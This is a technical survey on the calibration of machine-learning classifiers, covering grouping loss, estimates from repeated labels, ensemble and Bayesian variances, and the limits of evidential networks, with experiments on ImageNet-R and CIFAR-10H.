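### Image classifiers on unfamiliar images

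Perez-Lebel and colleagues applied the estimator to 15 image classifiers trained on ImageNet-1K, a collection of 1.2 million images in 1,000 classes. Their main test set was ImageNet-R, which has 30,000 images showing 200 of these classes as paintings, toys, tattoos, origami and other renditions. Because there were too few images per class to study each class separately, they used top-label calibration, which concerns only the predicted class.

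They sorted the scores into 15 bins of equal width. The tree split the images using the outputs of the network's penultimate layer, with an average of at least 30 training images per region. They repeated the analysis after isotonic recalibration, which replaces the scores with a non-decreasing step function fitted to held-out labels. The table gives some of the results on ImageNet-R, including larger versions of two of the networks:

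| Model | Accuracy | Calibration loss | Calibration loss after recalibration | Grouping loss, lower bound | Lower bound after recalibration |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ConvNeXt Large | 34.8% | 0.029 | 0.000 | 0.055 | 0.060 |
| ViT B-16 | 30.1% | 0.044 | 0.000 | 0.019 | 0.021 |
| ConvNeXt Tiny | 29.0% | 0.017 | 0.000 | 0.036 | 0.039 |
| ViT L-16 | 27.4% | 0.096 | 0.000 | 0.044 | 0.043 |
| ResNet-18 | 20.4% | 0.057 | 0.000 | 0.010 | 0.009 |
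| AlexNet | 12.6% | 0.063 | 0.000 | 0.003 | 0.003 |

Recalibration removed nearly all the calibration loss but left the grouping loss almost unchanged. For ConvNeXt Tiny, a lower bound of 0.039 on the grouping loss means the typical difference between the recalibrated score and the true probability is at least 0.20.

Comparing ConvNeXt Tiny with ViT B-16 shows why this matters when choosing a model. The two are almost equally accurate. Before recalibration, ConvNeXt looks better, with a calibration loss of 0.017 against 0.044, and it still does when the lower bound on the grouping loss is added (0.053 against 0.063). After recalibration only the grouping loss is left, and ViT's lower bound is smaller, at 0.021 against 0.039. This removes the reason for preferring ConvNeXt, though it does not prove that ViT's scores are closer to the true probabilities, because both figures are lower bounds.

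The changes after recalibration also indicate how precise the estimator is. Isotonic recalibration can merge level sets but not split them, so the true grouping loss can rise but not fall. Yet the estimate for DenseNet-121, another network in the study, fell from 0.013 to 0.010. Differences of a few thousandths between models are therefore hard to interpret.

Networks are also hard to compare with each other, because the tree searches for regions in each network's own features. AlexNet's low figure might mean its errors are evenly spread, or that its features are too crude to show where they are concentrated. The study found the largest grouping losses mostly among the more accurate networks, which fits either explanation.

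### Grouping diagrams

Perez-Lebel and colleagues show the spread by adding the regions to a reliability diagram. In this grouping diagram, each bin has its usual point for the overall frequency of positives, plus a point for the frequency in each of its regions. The further apart the region points are, the larger the grouping loss. Each region point has a 95% confidence interval, and regions whose interval contains the bin's overall frequency appear in grey.

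These diagrams use only two regions of equal size per bin, which makes them easy to read but gives a weaker bound. In the diagram for the recalibrated ConvNeXt Tiny on ImageNet-R, the calibration curve is close to the diagonal, but the region points are well above and below it. So the network is strongly overconfident on one half of the images and underconfident on the other.

The paper concludes from the images in each region that the splits reflected how realistic an image was and what kind of rendition it showed. When the images were grouped by rendition type instead, predictions for sketches were correct more often than predictions with the same scores for images in general, and predictions for embroidery, cartoons and tattoos were correct less often. A user who knows that an image shows a tattoo could therefore improve on the network's confidence without looking inside the network.

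### Little or nothing on familiar data

The results were different on the ImageNet validation set, which contains ordinary photographs that were not used to train the networks. The table compares the lower bounds before recalibration on this set, on ImageNet-R, and on two versions of ImageNet-C, which contains artificially corrupted photographs. One version used a random choice of 19 corruptions and the other used only snow, both at the highest severity.

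| Model | ImageNet-1K validation | ImageNet-C, mixed | ImageNet-C, snow | ImageNet-R |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ConvNeXt Large | 0.002 | 0.016 | 0.030 | 0.055 |
| ConvNeXt Tiny | 0.002 | 0.008 | 0.021 | 0.036 |
| ViT L-16 | 0.001 | 0.016 | 0.013 | 0.044 |
| ViT B-16 | 0.000 | 0.007 | 0.005 | 0.019 |
| DenseNet-161 | −0.001 | 0.004 | 0.019 | 0.023 |

Perez-Lebel and colleagues report no substantial grouping loss for any network on the ordinary photographs. For most networks, the bound was higher with snow alone than with mixed corruptions. The researchers suggest that different corruptions create differences in opposite directions, which cancel when a region contains several corruptions.

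A language experiment showed the same pattern. It used BART Large, fine-tuned on questions from five of the ten topics in the Yahoo Answers dataset. Given a question title and a statement such as "This text is about Science & Mathematics", the model estimated the probability that the statement was true. On new questions from the same five topics, its accuracy was 88.2% and the lower bound was 0.000. On questions from the other five, its accuracy was 71.1% and the bound was 0.015, before and after recalibration.

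A lower bound of zero does not show that scores on familiar data are close to the true probabilities, because the spread could still be anything up to C(1 − C). On ImageNet, the true spread is probably close to that maximum, because clear photographs leave little label noise. At a calibrated score of 0.8, it would then be about 0.16, even though the estimated lower bound on the average spread over all scores is about zero.

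A near-zero bound shows that a tree could not find regions, in the network's own features, where the scores were systematically too high or too low. On familiar data, this is probably because the network's last layer was trained on the same features and the same kind of images, which removed most errors that a few simple thresholds could detect. The network had no such training on tattoos and embroidery. The jump in the bound between familiar and unfamiliar data is therefore good evidence that unfamiliar data create detectable errors, but weak evidence about how much the total spread differs.

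Perez-Lebel and colleagues acknowledge that a tree may fit complicated level sets poorly and leave a large residual. They also say that an upper bound on grouping loss would be needed to identify models that have none. By the two-population argument, such a bound would require repeated inputs or an assumption about how Q varies.

### Comparing with a stronger model

Charpentier and Fernandes Machado instead suggest replacing Q with Q̂, a high-capacity reference model's prediction for each input. They estimate the calibrated score with a recalibration function Ĉ, fitted on separate data, and take the average of d(Ĉ, Q̂) as the grouping loss. For the Brier score, this is the average of (Ĉ − Q̂)².

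This method is simple and gives an estimate for every input, but the estimate is neither an upper nor a lower bound. It can be too low if the reference model misses real differences, or too high if the model predicts differences that don't exist. The reference model also has to be better than the classifier, and an organisation with a better model would usually deploy it. The method therefore makes most sense when the better model is too slow or expensive for everyday use but can be run once for an audit.

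The labels provide a safeguard. The reference model's Brier score exceeds that of the true probabilities by E[(Q̂ − Q)²], so

Brier score of C − Brier score of Q̂ = grouping loss − E[(Q̂ − Q)²].

The last term cannot be negative, so the difference between the two Brier scores is a lower bound on the grouping loss, however bad the reference model is. The table compares the two calculations for a calibrated score of 0.7, with two equally large groups of inputs:

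| True probabilities | Reference predictions | True spread | Average of (C − Q̂)² | Difference in Brier scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 and 0.7 | 0.6 and 0.8 | 0 | 0.01 | −0.01 |
| 0.6 and 0.8 | 0.6 and 0.8 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| 0.6 and 0.8 | 0.5 and 0.9 | 0.01 | 0.04 | 0 |
| 0.5 and 0.9 | 0.6 and 0.8 | 0.04 | 0.01 | 0.03 |

The average of (C − Q̂)² can be four times too large or four times too small, while the difference in Brier scores never exceeds the true spread. In practice, both Brier scores should be computed on labels that neither model was fitted to. Errors in Ĉ raise the Brier score of the calibrated scores, so the recalibration function should be fitted on plenty of data. The region method is closely related, since it effectively uses the frequency in each region as the reference prediction.

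*Floodgate* (2020) provides lower confidence bounds for the minimum mean squared error gap, which measures how much adding some variables to others improves the best possible prediction. If the only other variable is the score, the gap is the grouping loss for the Brier score. The user can choose any model to predict the label, and a more accurate model gives a tighter bound. The method also requires information about the distribution of the inputs, which is a strong requirement for photographs or text, although for certain models it is enough to know the distribution up to some unknown parameters.

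### Plots for single variables and neighbourhoods

Analysts can also look for spread using a variable they already suspect is relevant. A variable-based calibration plot compares the average score with the frequency of positives at each value of that variable, such as each age. These plots are easy to explain and can show which patients a classifier gets wrong, whereas the regions from a tree in a network's penultimate layer may have no obvious meaning.

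However, a plot that averages over all scores can hide a spread. Suppose a calibrated classifier gives half the women a score of 0.3 and the other half 0.7, and the frequencies of positives in these two groups are 0.4 and 0.6. The women's average score and overall frequency are both 0.5, so a plot by sex shows no error for them. If as many men as women get each score, and the men's frequencies are 0.2 and 0.8, the spread is at least 0.01 at both scores. The plot can also show errors where there is no spread, such as when every score is too high by the same amount. A separate reliability diagram for each sex avoids both problems because it compares people with the same score.

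Local calibration plots group inputs by similarity instead of by a chosen variable. They compare the average score with the frequency of positives among inputs close to a given one, usually in a network's feature space. This can reveal errors nobody thought to look for, but the result depends on the measure of similarity and the size of the neighbourhood. A large neighbourhood averages out real differences, and a small one contains too few labels. As with regions, the inputs in a neighbourhood must have roughly the same score for the plot to measure the spread rather than the calibration error.

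### Using the regions for decisions and recalibration

*Decision from Suboptimal Classifiers* (2025) uses the regions of Perez-Lebel and colleagues to estimate how much worse decisions become because of the grouping loss. It then uses the same regions to correct the scores. Its method, called grouping loss adaptive recalibration, replaces each score with

E[Y | S, R],

the frequency of positives among inputs with the same score and region. In the earlier example, the inputs with a score of 0.7 would receive 0.6 or 0.8 instead. With exact frequencies, the new scores are calibrated and have a lower grouping loss than the original ones. The correction costs almost nothing extra, since the estimator has already calculated the frequencies.

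Smaller regions can make predictions worse when the class frequencies are estimated from few cases. *Random Forest Calibration* (2025) gives an example with decision trees that predict the frequency of each class in a leaf. A tree with a single leaf has no calibration loss and a grouping loss of 0.15. A more complex tree lowers the grouping loss to 0.12, but its leaves contain so few cases that the calibration loss rises to 0.29. The total expected loss increases from 0.5 to 0.75. The debiased estimator can subtract the average effect of this estimation noise from the measured spread, but a forecast for an individual patient still contains the noise.

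## What do repeated labels for the same input reveal?

Two labels for each input are enough to measure the spread if both are independent draws with the same probability Q. Two doctors who read the same scan separately might supply such a pair. Ahdritz and colleagues call k such labels a k-snapshot.

### The covariance of two labels

As in the closed form for the probit model, the probability that both labels are positive at a score of s is E[Q² | S = s]. Subtracting the square of the mean, C², gives the spread:

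V_Q(s) = P(both positive | S = s) − C².

This is the covariance of the two labels within the level set. The labels are independent for any one input. But if we know only the score, a positive first label is evidence that the input has a high true probability, which makes a positive second label more likely.

In the cancer example, suppose that each label is one doctor's independent diagnosis. Both labels are then positive for 0.5 × 1.0² + 0.5 × 0.2² = 52% of the patients with a score of 0.6. The spread is 0.52 − 0.36 = 0.16. Disagreements contain the same information. Two labels disagree with probability 2Q(1 − Q), so the disagreement rate is twice the average label noise. The three populations that looked identical with one label per patient now look different:

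| True probabilities at a score of 0.6 | Both positive | Disagree | Both negative | Spread |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 for everyone | 36% | 48% | 16% | 0 |
| 1.0 for half, 0.2 for half | 52% | 16% | 32% | 0.16 |
| 1.0 for 60%, 0 for 40% | 60% | 0% | 40% | 0.24 |

A few hundred pairs are enough to tell them apart. If there is no spread, the product (Y₁ − 0.6)(Y₂ − 0.6) has a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 0.24, so its average over 400 pairs has a standard error of 0.012. Smaller spreads take more data to detect. At a score of 0.7, a spread of 0.01 reaches twice the standard error at about 1,800 pairs. Unlike the region method of Perez-Lebel and colleagues, this estimate covers the whole spread and doesn't require finding the features that separate the groups.

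A similar product, (Y₁ − S)(Y₂ − S), requires no bins. Its expected value for an input with score S is (Q − S)², because the labels are independent. The average over all pairs therefore estimates E[(S − Q)²], which is the calibration loss plus the grouping loss for the Brier score. Half the disagreement rate estimates the irreducible loss. If two labels disagree on 30% of inputs, a classifier with a Brier score of 0.15 is as good as possible. If they disagree on only 2%, the irreducible loss is 0.01, and the best possible predictions would lower the same classifier's score by 0.14.

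### Training a model to predict pairs

The covariance describes a level set after the fact. Johnson, Tarlow and colleagues (2024), in *Experts Don't Cheat*, train a model to report the spread together with its prediction. The model learns from inputs with two labels each. It predicts the first label from the input, and then the second label from the input and the first label. Johnson and colleagues call this second step cheating. A model that already outputs Q gains nothing from it, because the first label carries no further information about the second. A model that averages over different inputs does gain, and the size of the gain gives the spread:

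V = p(1) × [p(1 | 1) − p(1)],

where p(1) is the predicted probability of a positive label and p(1 | 1) is the prediction after a positive first label. In the cancer example, p(1) is 0.6 and p(1 | 1) is 0.52/0.6 = 0.867, so V is 0.6 × 0.267 = 0.16.

A model is second-order calibrated if, among inputs that it does not distinguish, its prediction equals the mean of Q and its reported variance equals the variance of Q. Johnson and colleagues prove that this is equivalent to ordinary calibration for pairs of labels. Standard methods can therefore train such a model by minimising the log-loss on pairs.

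When there are many possible answers, they use the ratio p(y)/p(y | y) to measure confidence in an answer y. For a calibrated pair model, the share of inputs for which y has a true probability of zero is at most one minus this ratio. The ratio for the cancer patients is 0.6/0.867 = 0.69, so at most 31% of them can have no risk. The population described earlier, in which 31% have no risk and the rest have a risk of 0.87, reaches this limit.

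Johnson and colleagues tested the method on CIFAR-10H, which contains the 10,000 test images of CIFAR-10 with labels from at least 50 people per image. They treated the share of people who chose each class as its true probability. They first trained the models on other images with three labels each, then on pairs of labels for half of the CIFAR-10H images, and tested them on the other half. The better of two pair-prediction networks estimated an average variance of 0.054, summed over the ten classes, and its actual squared error was 0.052. On a harder version with extra classes and scrambled pixels, the figures were 0.153 and 0.150. The other network estimated its error less accurately, with a variance of 0.052 and an actual error of 0.068 on the original task. Both networks sometimes overfitted and produced negative variances, which are impossible, so the researchers added a penalty to discourage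 them.

In a second experiment, a small language model learned to answer requests such as "Tell me about digit 24 of π" from pairs of randomly chosen true statements about the digit. Early digits appeared more often in training, so the model learned them better. For the 2,506th digit, which it had not learned, the confidence ratio was 0.25 for a statement that the digit is six and 0.53 for a statement that it is even. About one digit in ten is a six and half are even, so a calibrated model would give about 0.1 and 0.5. The model was therefore overconfident about the six. Across the first 3,000 digits, the share of false statements was generally slightly below the limit that the ratio implies. The ratio occasionally exceeded 1, which a calibrated model would never produce, and it reached 10,000 or more for some malformed sentences.

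The third experiment concerned routes across a frozen lake with one unsafe patch. The experts in the training data always knew where the patch was, but the model was shown it only half the time. Both routes in a training pair avoided the same patch, so when the patch was hidden, one route across the ice made a similar second route more likely. The confidence ratio was therefore low for those crossings, and rejecting routes with low ratios left only the routes around the lake.

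### From the spread to the whole distribution

Two labels per input give the mean and variance of Q but not the shape of its distribution. The cancer example and the population with 31% at no risk have the same mean and variance, so pairs of labels cannot distinguish them. Three labels per patient can distinguish them, because all three are positive for 50.4% of patients in the cancer example and 45.1% in the other population. With 400 patients, that difference is about two standard errors.

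The probability that j labels for the same input are all positive is E[Q^j], so k labels per input are enough to estimate the first k moments of Q. Ahdritz and colleagues use this to define a hierarchy of calibration. Their predictor outputs a distribution of probabilities for each input, such as "half at 1.0 and half at 0.2". The predictor is higher-order calibrated if this distribution matches the actual distribution of Q among the inputs that receive the same output. It is kth-order calibrated if the output implies the correct distribution of k-snapshots (sets of k independent labels for one input) among those inputs. Ordinary calibration is the case k = 1, and the pair method of Johnson and colleagues covers k = 2.

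Higher-order calibration guarantees a correct split of the uncertainty at every output. Among the inputs that receive a given output, the average label noise that the predictor reports equals the true average, and the remaining uncertainty equals the grouping loss. This holds for every proper scoring rule. For the Brier score, two labels per input suffice, because Q(1 − Q) involves only the first two moments. The Shannon entropy is not a polynomial, so the number of labels must grow as the tolerance shrinks. The prediction can still be wrong when the noise estimate is correct, as when a model correctly reports no label noise for clear photographs but confidently names the wrong class for every one.

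Recovering the full distribution takes many labels per input. The fraction of positives among k labels differs from Q by at most 1/(2√k) on average, which is 0.35 for two labels, 0.10 for 25 and 0.05 for 100. Ahdritz and colleagues use this bound to prove that kth-order calibration approaches higher-order calibration at a rate of 1/√k. *ProbabilityBench* (Dai, Tang and colleagues, 2026) measured the gap on simulated cases with known true probabilities, such as short credit reports. With k = 2, even a predictor that exactly matches the distribution of snapshots can be far from the distribution of Q. For example, the average distance is 0.25 if every input has a true probability of 0.5.

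### Adding the distribution to a finished classifier

Ahdritz and colleagues give a procedure that needs no retraining:

1. Divide the inputs into cells according to the classifier's scores.
2. Collect k labels for each of a set of held-out inputs in every cell.
3. Replace the prediction for the cell with the list of label frequencies observed there.

With two classes, they prove that the result is within ε of kth-order calibration, with probability 1 − δ, if each cell has at least

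N = 2[(k + 1) log 2 + log(1/δ)]/ε²

held-out inputs. For k = 2, ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.05, that is about 1,000 inputs per cell. With ten classes, the number of possible snapshots replaces k + 1. It is 55 for two labels and 92,378 for ten, which raises the requirement to about 8,000 and 13 million inputs.

These numbers are sufficient but often much larger than necessary. Their theorem guarantees an estimate of 4Q(1 − Q) to within 0.1 with 95% confidence when each cell has about 74,000 pairs. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound for averages, gives the same guarantee with 738 pairs when applied directly to the disagreement rate.

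They tested the procedure on CIFAR-10H. An image classifier first learned from 45,000 ordinary CIFAR-10 images with one label each. The researchers then sorted the CIFAR-10H images into 100 bins, by predicted class and by the size of the highest probability in steps of 0.1. Half of the images supplied the snapshots and the other half served as the test set. The error is the average difference between the predicted and actual label noise of a bin, measured by the Shannon entropy:

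| Labels per image | Error in estimated label noise |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.501 |
| 2 | 0.307 |
| 5 | 0.158 |
| 10 | 0.088 |
| 50 | 0.026 |

Accuracy stayed at 91.2% throughout. The average entropy of the labels was 0.17, so estimating zero noise for every image should give an error of 0.17. The errors in the table must therefore be in a different unit or weighted differently, and only their decline is easy to interpret.

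Much of the decline comes from how the procedure calculates noise. If people are evenly split over an image, two labels still agree half the time, and the procedure then records no noise. For Q(1 − Q), the estimate is too low by a fraction 1/k of the true value, and multiplying it by k/(k − 1) corrects this. The experiment used the entropy of the raw snapshots without such a correction. In a second test, on 36,000 photographs of faces with ten labels each, the errors with two, four and ten labels were 57%, 23% and 7% of the error with one label. These ratios are close to 1/k, which fits this explanation. The improvement beyond k = 2 is therefore not evidence that two labels are too few to estimate V_Q.

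The images with the most spread relative to noise were mainly of objects at odd angles or in close crops. People recognised these easily, so a better classifier could predict their labels more accurately. The images with the most noise were mostly blurred or ambiguous. One of them, of a cat in a person's arms, looks clear, but the annotators disagreed about its label.

### Intervals for the true probability

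The spread also limits how many inputs can have a true probability far from a calibrated score. Every input with |Q − s| ≥ δ contributes at least δ² to the average of (Q − s)², which is V_Q(s). The share of such inputs is therefore at most V_Q(s)/δ², which is Chebyshev's inequality. Setting this share to α gives an interval that contains Q for at least 1 − α of the inputs with score s:

s ± √(V_Q(s)/α).

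For α = 0.1, a spread of 0.001 gives an interval of ±0.10, and a spread of 0.01 gives ±0.32. The spread of 0.16 in the cancer example gives ±1.26, which is too wide to exclude any probability. The coverage applies to the level set as a whole, so the 10% of inputs outside the interval could all belong to one recognisable group, such as patients under 30.

Ahdritz and colleagues derive narrower intervals from higher moments. If half the inputs have a true probability of 0.6 and half have 0.8, the fourth moment around the mean is 0.0001, and using it reduces the interval's half-width from 0.32 to 0.18. But with four labels per input, it takes about 200,000 inputs just to bring the standard error of the estimated moment down to the size of the moment itself.

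Johnson and colleagues also construct intervals for models whose scores and variance estimates may be wrong. For each held-out pair of labels, they calculate (Y₁ − S)(Y₂ − S)/v, where S is the model's score and v is its variance estimate, subject to a minimum. If these values average 3, the actual squared error is on average three times the estimated variance. They multiply every variance estimate by an upper confidence limit for this average and then apply Chebyshev's inequality. The resulting intervals are valid for any relationship between inputs and labels and can still be short. Barber's theorem rules out this combination for single labels when inputs never repeat, but it does not cover pairs. Their demonstration used a million pairs.

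### Checking a reported variance

Some models output a variance σ² alongside a mean prediction m. *The Minimax Rate of Perturbed Second-Order Calibration* (Ciosek, Rafiee and colleagues, 2026) measures the error of such a pair in two parts: the average gap between m and E[Q | m, σ²], and the average gap between m² + σ² and E[Q² | m, σ²]. If a model output a mean of 0.6 and a variance of 0.05 for the cancer patients, the first gap would be 0 and the second would be 0.52 − 0.41 = 0.11.

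The two expectations come from regressing Y₁ and the product Y₁Y₂ on the model's outputs. If the outputs are continuous and no assumptions are made, the estimation error may not shrink to zero even with unlimited data. Ciosek and colleagues add a little random noise to the outputs, which makes the expectations vary smoothly. The estimation error then shrinks almost as fast as 1/√n, and they prove that no method can beat that rate. The guarantee applies only to the noisy outputs, so a user has to deploy those.

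The same regressions can correct the model, by replacing m and σ² with the estimated mean and variance of Q. Ciosek and colleagues call this second-order Platt scaling. In a simulation with 20,000 pairs, it reduced the error from 0.37 to 0.04. They also used real votes on the sentiment of 300 items about the weather, with 20 votes per item, to test whether the method could find items on which two new voters would disagree. Among the top 5% of items, it found 46 disagreements per 100, compared with 31 for a method that corrected only the mean and 50 for perfect knowledge. Because the researchers constructed the model outputs so that the mean alone would be uninformative, the test does not show how much a trained classifier would gain.

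*Can we trust our models?* (Hoarau, 2026) defines "epistemic calibration", a much weaker test despite the similar name, for models that output a distribution of probabilities, and estimates it from one label per input. The definition requires that, among inputs with the same predicted distribution, the frequency of positives equals the mean of that distribution. A model that gives all the cancer patients the same distribution, with a mean of 0.6, therefore passes regardless of the variance it reports.

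### Are the labels independent?

All these methods assume that the labels for an input are independent draws. If they are not, the covariance has a second part:

Cov(Y₁, Y₂ | S = s) = V_Q(s) + E[Cov(Y₁, Y₂ | X) | S = s].

Suppose every scan has a true probability of 0.6, but the second doctor copies the first doctor's diagnosis a quarter of the time. The covariance is then 0.25 × 0.24 = 0.06, although the spread is zero. Researchers cannot detect this mistake from pairs alone, because a population with a real spread of 0.06 would produce the same data. They have to prevent it when they collect the labels. Having annotators work separately prevents copying, and choosing them at random for each input prevents two people's habits from affecting every pair.

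Labels for the same photograph can be independent even when most people share a bias, such as mistaking a certain breed of dog for a wolf. The covariance then correctly measures the spread of Q, but Q is the probability that a person says "wolf", which may be high even when the animal is a dog. *JABER* (2026), a method for checking annotations by people and AI systems, therefore treats correct labels and shared bias as competing explanations for agreement.

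*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) found a strong overlap in errors among nine AI judges. All nine were wrong on the same 51 items (5.1%), whereas independent errors would produce fewer than one such item. The average correlation between two judges' errors was 0.39, which makes the panel worth about 9/(1 + 8 × 0.39) = 2.2 independent votes. This correlation is measured across items, so differences in item difficulty would produce it even if the judges' errors were independent on each item.

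*Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) measures the two kinds of dependence separately for numerical estimates. After the study subtracted the average error on each item, repeated answers from the same model had correlations between −0.01 and 0.03, as expected from independent sampling. Across items, the errors of different models had correlations between 0.41 and 0.83. Collecting more answers per item would therefore give a more precise estimate of the distribution of the models' answers, but it would not remove the error the models share.

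How much independence a study needs depends on its purpose. *Surrogate Representation Inference for Text and Image Annotations* (2025) uses human labels to learn about the correct label, and assumes that errors come from inattention or simple mistakes rather than biases related to the content. Measuring the spread of people's judgments requires less independence, because a bias that depends only on the content becomes part of Q. But Q then also depends on the instructions. Dai and colleagues use simulated cases partly for this reason and partly because any finite set of annotations has sampling error. Even with 50 annotators, the share who choose a class has a standard error of 0.07 when opinion is evenly divided.

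Researchers can collect independent labels without asking the same people to label every item. *AltRA-Test* (2026), a test of whether an AI judge can stand in for human annotators, works when each person labels only a few items. In its simulations, tasks with few labels per item or only two possible labels needed more items.

### Outcomes that happen only once

Many important labels can be observed only once, such as whether a patient survives for five years, and Ahdritz and colleagues acknowledge that their method cannot be used for such outcomes. Asking several doctors for a forecast does not solve the problem, because their answers reflect how doctors judge the case. If every doctor expects the patient to survive, the labels all agree, but the true probability of survival given the record could still be 0.7.

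Two patients with identical records can serve as a pair, because Q is defined by the record. Their outcomes must be independent given that record, so two members of one household in an epidemic would not qualify. In Lee and Barber's setting, 10,000 cases spread over a million equally common records contain about 50 such pairs. With 50 pairs, the estimated average of (S − Q)² would have a standard error of up to about 0.035, which is small enough to detect a very large spread but not a moderate one. Without matching records or assumptions about how Q varies, outcomes again give only a lower bound on that average.

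## Do ensembles and Bayesian methods already report this spread?

Many classifiers output a variance with every prediction without needing repeated labels. The variance may come from disagreement among several networks, from the width of a Bayesian posterior, or directly from a single network. An exact Bayesian posterior with correct assumptions gives the conditional spread, but the variances that practitioners can compute usually don't. In a test against known label frequencies, most of them were far too small.

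### Disagreement within an ensemble

An ensemble consists of several copies of one network, each with different random starting weights and a different random order of training data. The benchmark in *probly* (2026) uses ten copies, averages their predictions and splits the entropy of the average into two parts:

entropy of the average prediction = average entropy of the copies' predictions + remainder.

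The average entropy is meant to measure label noise, and the remainder is meant to measure uncertainty about the model. With two classes, analysts often use the variance of the copies' scores in place of the remainder. Dropout, which takes less compute than training an ensemble, switches off random parts of a single network on each of several passes. *A Ground-Truth Framework for Uncertainty Disentanglement with Posterior Risk* (2026) treats these passes like members of an ensemble.

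Ensemble variance measures how much similar models differ on one input, while the conditional spread measures how much the true probability differs among inputs with the same score. Suppose five models all ignore the feature that separates the high-risk half from the low-risk half in the cancer example. All five give every patient a score of 0.6, so the ensemble variance is zero, while V_Q(0.6) is 0.16. The entropy split attributes all 0.67 to label noise, when the correct amounts are 0.25 for label noise and 0.42 for ignorance. If the training data clearly show that the feature matters, V_B(0.6) is also close to 0.16.

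The ensemble variance can also be positive when the spread is zero. Suppose the true probability is 0.6 for every patient, but the five models give scores of 0.50, 0.55, 0.60, 0.65 and 0.70 because their training varied. The ensemble variance is 0.005, even though the average score is correct for every patient and the spread is zero.

A standard identity explains both cases. For a single input, with S̄ the average of the models' scores,

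average of (score − Q)² = (S̄ − Q)² + variance of the scores.

An ensemble shows only the variance of its members' scores. The spread behind a calibrated average score is the mean of (S̄ − Q)² over the level set, which depends on Q. *A Novel Framework for Uncertainty Quantification via Proper Scores* (Gruber, 2025) extends this kind of split between variance and bias to proper scoring rules in general. The variance term covers variation due to the training data or the model's parameters, and the bias term covers the error of the average prediction. Adding more members that share the same error does not change the bias.

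### When a Bayesian posterior is right

For each input, a Bayesian method gives the mean B and the posterior variance of Q, Var(Q | D, X). V_Q(s) is V_B(s) plus the average of this variance over inputs with score s. If B is the score, it is constant on each level set, so V_B(s) is zero and the average posterior variance equals V_Q(s). If another classifier supplies the scores, the posterior variance leaves out V_B(s). In the cancer example with a small training set, it was 0.12 out of a spread of 0.16.

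This result requires a prior that matches how the true function arose, a likelihood that matches how the labels arise, and an exact calculation. Ahdritz and colleagues point out that the usual guarantee for Bayesian methods is that the posterior concentrates around the truth as data grow, if the model class contains the truth and the calculation is feasible. Analysts often cannot check the first condition, and exact inference is very difficult for flexible models such as neural networks.

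A wrong model class can make the posterior far too narrow. Suppose a Bayesian model leaves out the decisive feature and assumes one common probability for all patients with a score of 0.6. With a uniform prior and 10,000 such patients, 6,000 of them positive, the posterior has a mean of 0.6 and a standard deviation of 0.005, while the true probabilities have a standard deviation of 0.4. More data would narrow the posterior further without changing the spread of the true probabilities.

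Johnson and colleagues tested an ensemble and a Gaussian process (a Bayesian method with a prior directly on functions) on a problem with a single input variable, where the true probability varies slowly in some places and rapidly in others. With a large training set, both methods reported low uncertainty in a region where they failed to fit the true probability. Approximate inference can cause errors even when the model class is right. In the random-features model of Clarté and colleagues, for instance, the Laplace approximation has the same width for every input.

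### Networks that predict a distribution

An evidential network outputs a whole distribution over probabilities in a single pass, which makes it much cheaper than an ensemble. With two classes, the output is usually a pair of numbers, α and β, that define a Beta distribution with

mean m = α/(α + β) and variance m(1 − m)/(α + β + 1).

The sum α + β works like a number of observations, so a larger sum means a narrower distribution. The training data normally contain one label per input.

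Bengs, Hüllermeier and Waegeman (2022), in *Pitfalls of Epistemic Uncertainty Quantification through Loss Minimisation*, argue that such training cannot produce honest variances. A common loss for these networks averages an ordinary loss over the predicted distribution. For the Brier score, a distribution with mean m and variance σ² has the loss

(m − y)² + σ²

when the label is y. Any reported variance adds to the loss, so the best output is always a single point with no variance. Bengs and colleagues prove the same for every convex loss, including the log-loss. In a coin-tossing problem, the best output is the observed frequency of heads with complete certainty, whether the coin has been tossed ten times or 100,000 times.

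Designers therefore add a reward for wide distributions, usually λ times the entropy. Bengs and colleagues require that the reported uncertainty shrink as data accumulate and vanish in the limit. They argue that it fails to shrink when λ is small and fails to vanish when λ is large, although their bounds may not cover every value in between. Reducing λ as the dataset grows would help, but then the designer would be choosing the uncertainty by hand.

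The underlying problem is a lack of feedback. Training data contain labels and not true probabilities, so nothing in them shows how widely the probabilities vary. For inputs that a network does not distinguish, the expected loss of any predicted distribution P is

C × L(P, 1) + (1 − C) × L(P, 0),

where L(P, y) is the loss when the label is y. Only the frequency of positives, C, matters. The best output at a score of 0.6 is therefore the same for the three populations with spreads of 0, 0.16 and 0.24. A loss on pairs of labels can tell them apart because it also depends on E[Q²].

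Bengs and colleagues also simulated a fair coin and a coin that lands heads 5% of the time. They measured the width of the best output by its entropy over 1,000 bins, which is zero for a single point and about 10 bits for a uniform distribution:

| Reward, λ | Fair coin, 10 tosses | Fair coin, 100,000 tosses | 5% coin, 100,000 tosses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.00001 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| 0.1 | 7.4 | 1.6 | 1.6 |
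| 1 | 9.6 | 3.2 | 3.2 |
| 10 | 10.0 | 4.9 | 4.9 |

They conclude that for large λ the output stays far from a single point even with huge samples, but in this simulation the width does shrink with more data. The figures for λ of 0.1 or more fit a variance of roughly λ/(2N) after N tosses, which is what a single entropy reward for the whole dataset would produce. The 3.2 bits correspond to a standard deviation of only about 0.002, close to the 0.0016 of a Bayesian posterior for the fair coin.

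The simulation is more convincing about the arbitrary role of λ. The variance of a Bayesian posterior is roughly q(1 − q)/N, where q is the probability of heads. To match this variance, λ must be 0.5 for the fair coin and about 0.1 for the other, so no single value works for both.

### Replies to the argument

Shen, Ryu and colleagues (2024), in *Are Uncertainty Quantification Capabilities of Evidential Deep Learning a Mirage?*, found an error in the proofs, which take the entropy of a single point to be zero when it is minus infinity. But their own analysis supports the main conclusion. They show that several popular losses, which designers had justified in different ways, all fit the network to a fixed target. With two classes and a uniform prior, the target is

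Beta(1 + Q/λ, 1 + (1 − Q)/λ).

For inputs that the network does not distinguish, C replaces Q in the formula. At C = 0.6, the reported variance is 0.019 if λ is 0.1 and 0.002 if λ is 0.01, regardless of the spread. The formula does not depend on the sample size, because these losses include the reward for every training example. When Shen and colleagues trained such networks on increasing amounts of real data, accuracy rose but the reported ignorance stayed almost constant.

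*On Second-Order Scoring Rules for Epistemic Uncertainty Quantification* (2023), by the same three authors as the original argument, extends the negative result. It finds no meaningful loss function computed on single labels that would reward a learner for reporting its uncertainty faithfully.

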